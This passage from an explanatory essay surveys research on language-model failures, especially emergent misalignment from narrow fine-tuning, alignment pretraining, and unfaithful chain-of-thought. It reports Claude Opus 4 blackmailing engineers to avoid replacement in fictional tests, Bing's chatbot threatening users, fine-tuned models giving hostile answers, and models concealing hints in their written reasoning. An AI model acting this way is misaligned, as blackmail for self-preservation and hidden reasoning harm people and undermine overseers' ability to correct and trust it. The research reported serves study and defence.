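Adding a multiple of $v$ while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also monitor the trait during fine-tuning by measuring how far the model's internal vectors point along $v$. The Anthropic team found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along these directions, which fits the persona account.

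Nadaf went further by intervening in the training itself. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he extracted a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B's internal vectors that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. He used the same words for both speakers so that only the description of the speaker differed. Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the model without harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

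This is good evidence that the misalignment depends on something that was already in the model. But the removal also kept the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have blocked the learning itself and not just its effect on other behavior. The starting model had also gone through post-training, so the experiment can't show that the directions came from pre-training. The control also failed when Nadaf trained the model on the original code datasets. The models trained on insecure code gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the same code with the educational framing gave 4.5–8.0%.

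### From villains on web pages to misaligned answers

If the characters come from pre-training, researchers should be able to find the kind of text the models learned them from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, located features like OpenAI's in four open models and searched a million web pages for the text that activated them most. They found many stories about villains and domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one such feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

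They then fine-tuned models on the pages themselves, which mostly made them incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that was also incoherent in 32% of its answers. Question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini had written from the same pages produced more misalignment, with up to 10.4% misaligned answers in Gemma 3. Pairs based on random web pages gave 4.0% at the same training settings, so the subject matter accounts for part of the misalignment.

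Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant rather than teaching a new one, and that a web page in the wrong format does this badly. That is plausible, though text written by a language model may also have other properties that matter. Even if a page strongly activates a feature, the model may not have learned the feature from that page, and nobody outside the companies knows which pages these models were trained on.

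### Changing how pre-training text portrays AI

The most direct test is to change the pre-training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most text about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

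They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, for example when designing its own successor. The table shows how often it chose the harmful one before any post-training:

| Text about AI | Questions covered by the synthetic documents | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
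| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers had generated the synthetic documents from the first group of questions, so the second group is the fairer test. On that second group, adding stories about badly behaved AI had no effect, while adding stories about well-behaved AI made a very large difference. The evidence that existing web text does harm therefore comes mainly from the version with most text about AI removed. But that filter dropped 9.3% of the pre-training documents, including neutral discussions of AI, so we can't tell from this result whether the hostile portrayals were to blame.

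Some of the effect remained after the models received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained with the bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress a behaviour more easily if the model has seen a lot of it.

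These experiments show that pre-training text about AI can change how a model answers as an AI. They used a fairly small model and multiple-choice questions, and the error bars reflect different wordings of the prompt, not repeated training runs. They also do not test the other half of the persona account, that narrow fine-tuning selects a character, because none of these models went through harmful fine-tuning.

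### Blackmail in tests of Claude

Anthropic has given a similar explanation for the behaviour of one of its own models. In 2025 tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that it could be replaced (Euronews, 2026). Models from other companies did similar things. In May 2026, Anthropic said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical post, covers such behaviour, including blackmail to avoid a shutdown. According to a passage from the post quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the model most likely learned the behaviour through science fiction.

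The evidence in Anthropic's public summary, *Teaching Claude why*, is mostly about remedies. Training on prompts very similar to the test reduced blackmail but didn't improve behaviour in a separate assessment. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved alignment even though these texts looked nothing like the tests. This agrees with the results of Tice and colleagues. But such training could override a tendency whatever its origin, so its success doesn't show that stories about AIs behaving badly caused the blackmail.

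People have offered the same explanation for an earlier incident. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, declared its love for a journalist and threatened other users. It behaved like a rogue AI in fiction, but outsiders had no access to the model or its training data, and nobody has published an experiment that tests the explanation.

### Which models become misaligned

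Attempts to repeat the insecure-code experiment have had mixed results. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and tried it on 12 open models, with two training runs for each. They compared every model with a copy trained on secure code to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model's completion described ending the friendship when it was trained on secure code and going after the person with a gun when it was trained on insecure code.

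Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. But Vetter and colleagues got misaligned answers from models with 7 to 27 billion parameters by training them on bad medical, legal or security advice, so misalignment doesn't generally require a large model. Insecure code seems to be a weaker trigger than bad advice.

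The effect also appeared late. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code at the last checkpoint before they became measurably misaligned. This does not fit well with the simplest version of the persona account, in which the model learns to write bad code by becoming malicious, because both changes should then appear together. But the model may start to become malicious before the tests can detect it. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the model still showed no misalignment at that level.

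It is also uncertain how easily the effect goes away. Wang and colleagues found that 35 small training steps on secure code reduced misalignment in their GPT-4o model to 0.1%, and the same amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reported an even faster recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, after only 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao, Gong and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and a further round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. They didn't repeat the GPT-4o experiment, so it is unclear whether the same flaw affects it.

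The measured rate of misaligned answers also depends on how researchers score them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers repeatedly with different judge models and slightly different rules, and the share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd text. Training on unpopular tastes in art and music led to 5.9% misaligned answers, and training on jokes about bodily functions led to 4.5%. A similar rate after training on insecure code would therefore be weak evidence that the model had learned from the malice in the code.

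### Other explanations for the spread

The results with harmless text suggest that fine-tuning may wear away a model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that started out better aligned lost more of their alignment. But the loss of safety training can't be the whole cause. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version when fine-tuned on bad advice.

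Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer the most developed alternative in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that a fine-tuned model generalises from its training examples to similar prompts, as any trained network does, and that the idea of an evil character adds little. Using the model before fine-tuning, they measured how similar its internal vector for each test prompt was to the average vector for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

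*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal vectors before fine-tuning can help predict its alignment scores afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads more readily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. For example, a model that has learned to tutor badly in one subject also tutors badly in others, but does less harm when asked for a critique.

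Li and colleagues also changed the format of datasets while keeping their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer code. Models trained on the code versions showed misalignment about half as often as models trained on the advice versions. This doesn't necessarily count against the persona account, because it is harder to infer an author's intentions from a wrong line in a program than from dangerous advice to a patient.

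Their other results are harder to reconcile with a single evil character. The internal direction linked to misalignment after insecure code had almost nothing in common with the direction after bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Telling a model to be evil also produced a different pattern, in which closeness to the training data made little difference on average, although the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the four models.

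The similarity and persona accounts may be compatible. Similarity predicts *where* a model will misbehave, while the persona account is meant to explain why its answers to distant prompts become malicious instead of merely inaccurate. A character that fine-tuning has only partly selected could well appear more often in settings that resemble its training data. But an account with thousands of possible characters can fit almost any result unless its proponents specify in advance which character a dataset will select.

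Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data, so nobody has yet compared the explanations directly. For their benchmark, a step towards such a comparison, they trained eight open models on 13 datasets in the same way, nearly always with a matching harmless version, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, from deception to flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, so if fine-tuning does select a character, that character varies.

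## What it takes to show that an explanation names the cause

All the failures in this table come from systems that predict tokens, so researchers had to look for a more specific cause in each case.

| Failure | Cause named | Main evidence | Rivals excluded | Did a repair based on it work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased completions | Associations in the training text | Retraining open models on changed text | Post-training and decoding, for GPT-3 | Yes for gender in open models; untested on GPT-3 |
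| Glitch tokens | Too little training on the token | Training counts; models that share a tokeniser | Ignorance of the string itself | Yes, for 85% of problem tokens |
| Drift after a repeated word | The network treats the repeats as first tokens | Proof; switching off neurons | A chance likeness in attention patterns | Yes, in a few published examples |
| Errors on ciphers | Bias towards likely text | Predictions made in advance; matched test sentences | Tokenisation, long working or memorisation as the only cause | None tested |
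| Invented facts | Rare facts, and too little training to abstain | Proof; small training experiments; changed features | False training text and random sampling, since neither is necessary | Partly |
| Loops | Learned copying, plus decoding that favours likely tokens | Changed decoding and training | A poor search for probable text | Yes, with side effects |
| Failures at path-finding and reversal | The order of the training examples and the shortcuts they offer | Retraining in another order | Left-to-right writing on its own | Largely, in experiments |
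| Gibberish from ChatGPT and Claude | Faulty serving software | For Claude, a bug reproduced in isolation | For that bug, anything learned in training | Yes |
| Goblins | A reward for playful answers | Scores of rival answers; counts during training | An internet trend | No published result |
| Hostility after narrow fine-tuning | A character the model already knew | Changed features and training data | Insecure code alone; lost safety training alone | Yes in one model, perhaps by blocking learning |

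A successful repair is good evidence for a cause only if it would have failed under the rival explanations. Splitting a glitch token into familiar pieces wouldn't help if the model had learned nothing about the string, so success is evidence against that explanation. An instruction not to mention goblins could work whatever caused the habit, so its success doesn't help identify the cause.

### Why this answer and not another

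The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference* (1993), points out that many requests for an explanation have the form "Why this rather than that?" A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India had one when other countries with the same drought didn't. India's lack of food reserves might explain that. Philosophers call such explanations contrastive. A good one usually names a cause of what happened that was missing in the comparison case.

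Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke. A complete account of why may not help him, because many causes of the smoke also make the car run normally. Removing one of them might only stop the engine. He needs to know why the car is smoking *rather than* running as usual.

Next-token prediction alone can't explain why a model gave a wrong answer. DeepSeek gave three wrong birthdays for Kalai by predicting tokens, but it would have given the right one in the same way. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make this point with two imaginary models, one trained on baseball and the other on baking. The difference in training explains why the baseball model knows who pitched well in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. Next-token prediction can't explain this because both models do it.

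The right explanation also depends on what you compare the failure with. Faulty kernels explain why ChatGPT wrote gibberish one day and not the day before, but not why it wrote gibberish instead of showing an error message. It showed no error because the software picks a token from whatever probabilities it receives, even if they are wrong.

Lipton connects contrastive explanation with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that share every possible cause except one. Ideally, he writes, we would compare a case with itself. To find out why a patient fell ill, for example, we would look at the same patient without the illness and check what else was different. Since this is impossible, we compare the patient with a similar person who stayed healthy.

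Researchers can get much closer to this ideal with language models. They can run the same network on the same prompt and change only the decoding method, as Holtzman and colleagues did to study loops. They can also take a saved copy of a model and repeat part of its training with different pronouns, as the Pythia team did. When researchers compare two finished models, as with the glitch tokens of GPT-NeoX and OLMo, the models usually differ in several ways. Lipton leaves open how to explain a contrast when several causes differ.

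### Background conditions and difference-makers

A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but normally only the spark explains why it started. The oxygen was also there when nothing was burning, so it is a background condition, and the spark is the difference-maker. In a laboratory chamber kept free of oxygen, an oxygen leak could be the difference-maker instead.

Mill thought it arbitrary to single out one of an event's many causes, according to a book review from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré disagreed. I think contrastive explanation, which means explaining why one thing happened rather than another, settles most of this dispute for language models. People choose which cases to compare, and the facts then determine which causes differ between them.

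Next-token prediction is therefore not always a background condition. The training task made a difference between Jeon and colleagues' two small models, and only the diffusion model could use pairs of letters in reverse. But the training task can't fully explain why one model gives two different answers, because it is the same for both.

The training task can be part of the explanation for an error, along with something that varies between cases. GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl" because "own" is the more probable word, and the training task explains why probability affects what the model writes.

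### Explanations at different levels

Two explanations of the same failure can both be true. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply them to language models:

- The computational level concerns the problem the system has to solve and the ideal solution. For a language model, the main problem is predicting the next token.
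- The algorithmic level concerns the steps and representations the system uses to approximate that solution.
- The implementation level concerns how the network's weights and units carry out those steps.

Ku and colleagues compare this to explaining how birds fly. Aerodynamics limits how any bird can fly, but species flap and soar differently, and studying their muscles is a separate task.

McCoy and colleagues found that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30, but only 17% if it was 29. A computational-level explanation is that 30 is more common in text, so a system trained to predict text should favour it. At the algorithmic level, GPT-4 might estimate the length roughly and then settle on a familiar number, though this is only a guess. An implementation-level explanation would identify the attention heads and neurons involved. None of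 these explanations would make the others false.

A computational account is also useful when its predictions fail. An ideal predictor's probabilities for an event and its opposite would add up to 1, but when GPT-4 was asked for such probabilities, the ones it stated consistently didn't. Ku and colleagues suggest using such deviations to find behaviour that needs an explanation at another level.

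Two explanations are rivals only if they answer the same question. High-inflow words and repetitive documents are rival explanations of loops. The theorem about rare facts and the "can't answer" features found in Claude are not rivals, because the theorem concerns an average error rate and the features concern individual answers.

Marr's levels also leave out some of the causes in the table. They describe how a system works now, whereas the goblins came at least partly from a reward that OpenAI had used earlier in training. A rounding error on a chip can spoil the output even if the weights are correct. For failures like these, asking what changed is often more useful.

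### Describing the task or explaining the computation

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) criticise the common argument that a language model can't have some mental ability because it only predicts tokens or does linear algebra. They call this the Redescription Fallacy, and reply that one might as well say that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers hitting strings. The argument works only with evidence that a system of this kind can't have the ability.

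The same mistake occurs in explanations of failures as in explanations of abilities. A piano hammer hits a string for every note, right or wrong, so the hammer's movement can't explain why a pianist played a wrong one. "It only predicts tokens" describes the task that a model learned in pre-training and the form of its output, but not what the network calculates to choose a token.

Grzankowski and colleagues add that if the simplest description were the best explanation, we should say that models only multiply numbers. Hardly anyone stops there, because this description ignores what the network was trained to do. They argue that stopping at token prediction also ignores something, namely the relations between words that the model has learned. They also argue that post-training has given models a new function, much as Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after its maker adapted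 it for children. That argument is less useful here, because a model's new function doesn't explain why it made a mistake.

According to Millière and Buckner, researchers often can't determine what a model is capable of from its architecture, training objective, size and training data alone. They also need to test its behaviour and examine what happens inside the trained network.

Ku and colleagues consider the training task a sensible place to start an explanation because people define it explicitly, which makes it one of the few things about these models that we understand well. McCoy and colleagues used it to predict that accuracy would fall when the right answer was unlikely text, and their tests confirmed this. Unlike the bare statement that a model predicts tokens, their claim could have turned out false, and it identifies which answers are more likely to be wrong.

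### What a proof about transformers leaves open

A theorem can show that no transformer of a certain kind can solve a task, or that some transformer can, but neither result shows what a trained model has learned. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the performance of trained models with seven theories of what transformers can do, and no theory fitted all the results.

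One of the tasks is majority, deciding whether a string of digits has more ones than zeros. Some theories assume hard attention, in which each attention head looks at exactly one position, and they predict that majority is too hard. Real attention can spread its weight evenly over all $n$ positions. If the value $x_i$ is 1 for a one and 0 for a zero, the head's output is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i$$

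which is above 0.5 exactly when ones are in the majority. For 11010 it is 0.6. Small transformers did learn the task and even solved it for longer strings than those in training. The proofs are correct, but they concern a simplified network that lacks the feature the task needs.

A theory can correctly predict that a model will fail and still give the wrong explanation. Several theories class parity (whether the number of ones in the input is odd) as hard because their version of a transformer can't express the solution. The trained models did fail, but they couldn't fit even their training examples. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the optimiser probably had trouble finding a solution, which is a different cause.

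A model may not learn a solution even if it can represent one, and assuming that it will is the opposite error. Frydenlund showed that a transformer can express a solution to the path-finding task, but ordinary training often doesn't find one. Altabaa and colleagues similarly found that the theories' predictions were much less reliable for tasks the theories classed as easy. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes relating such results to real trained models as a central challenge for the field.

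### Confounders in the training text

If a model often produces something that is common in its training text, a third factor may be responsible for both. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) studies how models complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in". A model might ignore the word "born" and answer "Chicago" just because that city often appears near Obama's name. It might also remember a particular sentence, or choose a place that often follows "was born in", whoever the subject is. Counts alone can't easily separate these possibilities, because famous people and places have high counts for all of them.

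A factor like fame is a confounder. If researchers can measure every relevant confounder $Z$, they can estimate the effect of $X$ on $Y$ without an experiment:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

Here $do(X)$ means that somebody sets $X$ to a chosen value instead of just observing it. Suppose that a model knows 75% of the facts stated often in its training text and 25% of those stated rarely. (These numbers are invented.) The apparent effect of repetition is 50 percentage points. But suppose also that 90% of the often-stated facts are about famous people, compared with 10% of the rare ones, and that the model's accuracy is as follows:

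| | Stated often | Stated rarely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Famous people | 80% | 70% |
| Obscure people | 30% | 20% |

If half of all the facts are about famous people, the formula gives 55% for facts stated often and 45% for facts stated rarely. Repetition then accounts for only 10 of the 50 points.

Using this method, Elazar and colleagues found that the shortcuts influenced the answers of the 32 models they tested. The result depends on a causal diagram they drew themselves, in which each missing arrow assumes that one factor has no direct effect on another. They call retraining on altered text the classic way to show causation but consider it highly impractical for large models. Several of the experiments on gender bias have since retrained smaller models this way.

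*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) uses a correlation and then an experiment to examine why models avoid unconventional phrasings, such as "explain me the plan". The main correlation was 0.79 across 80 verbs, and resampling the verbs gave a range of 0.69 to 0.86. That range makes it unlikely that the result depended on a lucky choice of verbs, but it can't rule out a confounder. In the experiment, which is more convincing, fine-tuning a model on more examples of the conventional phrasing strengthened its avoidance of the unconventional one.

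### Several circuits for one behaviour

Ablation is an experiment on the network itself, so it avoids most of these problems. Researchers often look beyond individual neurons and attention heads for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own. More than one circuit may reproduce the same behaviour.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In it they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logical operations in 536 different ways.

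These interpretations can describe different procedures. For example, a network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that not both are, or by checking for each of the two acceptable combinations in turn. The usual tests couldn't show which procedure the network "really" used. The number of interpretations grew rapidly with the size of the network, but fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. Language models are large but also learn a huge number of tasks, so it is hard to predict how serious the problem is for them.

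Three of the same researchers report in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) that small changes in the inputs or settings can lead to very different circuits. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) find this less worrying in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task similar to the copying in loops. The circuits differed depending on how common the copied tokens were in the training text, but the connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can detect a difference in mechanism, since it found one in small models built to follow two separate rules.

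*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found less reassuring results when it varied choices in the analysis, such as the ablation method, the prompts and the random seed. The circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, but they agreed in function hardly more than expected by chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly varied the input and kept their method fixed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Together, they suggest repeating an analysis with different methods before treating a circuit as *the* mechanism.

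Switching off (ablating) a neuron that normally causes a behaviour may change nothing because another part of the network takes over. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), Billy breaks a neighbour's window with a rock, and Suzy would have done it if he hadn't. Stopping Billy wouldn't have saved the window, but he still caused it to break. An ablation that does have an effect can also mislead, since it may simply have damaged the network.

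How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. By that standard, the patch for repeated words is useful if it reliably stops the drift, whether or not other circuits could explain the drift equally well.

### A model's account of its own reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that neither a model's explanation of its mistake nor the reasoning it wrote before answering is a reliable guide to how it computed the answer. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with something like a lookup table, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one.

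In other experiments, researchers put an answer into the prompt as a hint. Models often adopted the hint and then wrote a justification that didn't mention it. Two 2025 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint only about 25% and 39% of the time. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can exaggerate the problem, and they expect written reasoning to be more faithful on hard tasks, where a model needs the written steps to reach the answer.

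Many researchers still rely on a model's stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning, and 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that depended on the reasoning being faithful. Stated reasoning is better used as a source of hypotheses. For example, a model trained on wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. This suggested an explanation, but changing features inside a network was a much stronger test of it.

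### Tests that outsiders can't run

Most of the decisive tests require a model's weights, its training data or both. Ku and colleagues note that companies keep these private for many leading models, so outsiders can often study only the models' behaviour. Outsiders can't, for example, repeat ChatGPT's reinforcement learning with the reward for the Nerdy personality removed.

Researchers who can't inspect closed models test open ones and assume that the closed ones work the same way. This assumption is safer for a general tendency, such as learning stereotypes from text, than for the role of a particular neuron. Altabaa and colleagues found that large pre-trained models behaved differently from small transformers trained on a single task, so results from small models don't necessarily apply to large ones. Fully open models such as Olmo 3 help, but studying them can't show what happened in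 another company's training run.

The companies can run these tests, but they decide what to publish. OpenAI's brief explanation of ChatGPT's gibberish is credible, but outsiders cannot check it.

### Students who blame the training data

In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) tested whether people explain failures differently after training a model themselves. They asked 162 first-year students at a Finnish university why language models sometimes produce incorrect or strange text. The students then trained tiny transformers in a web browser on texts such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and could watch the output change from random characters to fairly coherent text. Afterwards, they answered the question again.

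The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the belief that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. Pope and Tedre interpret these changes as a shift towards better understanding of how models work.

The drop in misconceptions supports them, but the rise in appeals to training data is harder to judge. Students often wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short, which was probably true of the models they had just trained. Those explanations would be poor ones for the Thai characters in Claude's answers or GPT-4's trouble with ciphers. The question didn't describe a particular failure, so the students had nothing to compare and no way to rule out other causes. The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from answering the same question twice.

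A better test would give students two cases, such as a birthday the model made up and an English answer that switches to Thai, and ask what evidence would reveal the cause of each. Students who understood the process would look for different evidence in the two cases. Anyone who blamed the training data for both without asking for evidence would only have learned a new stock answer.
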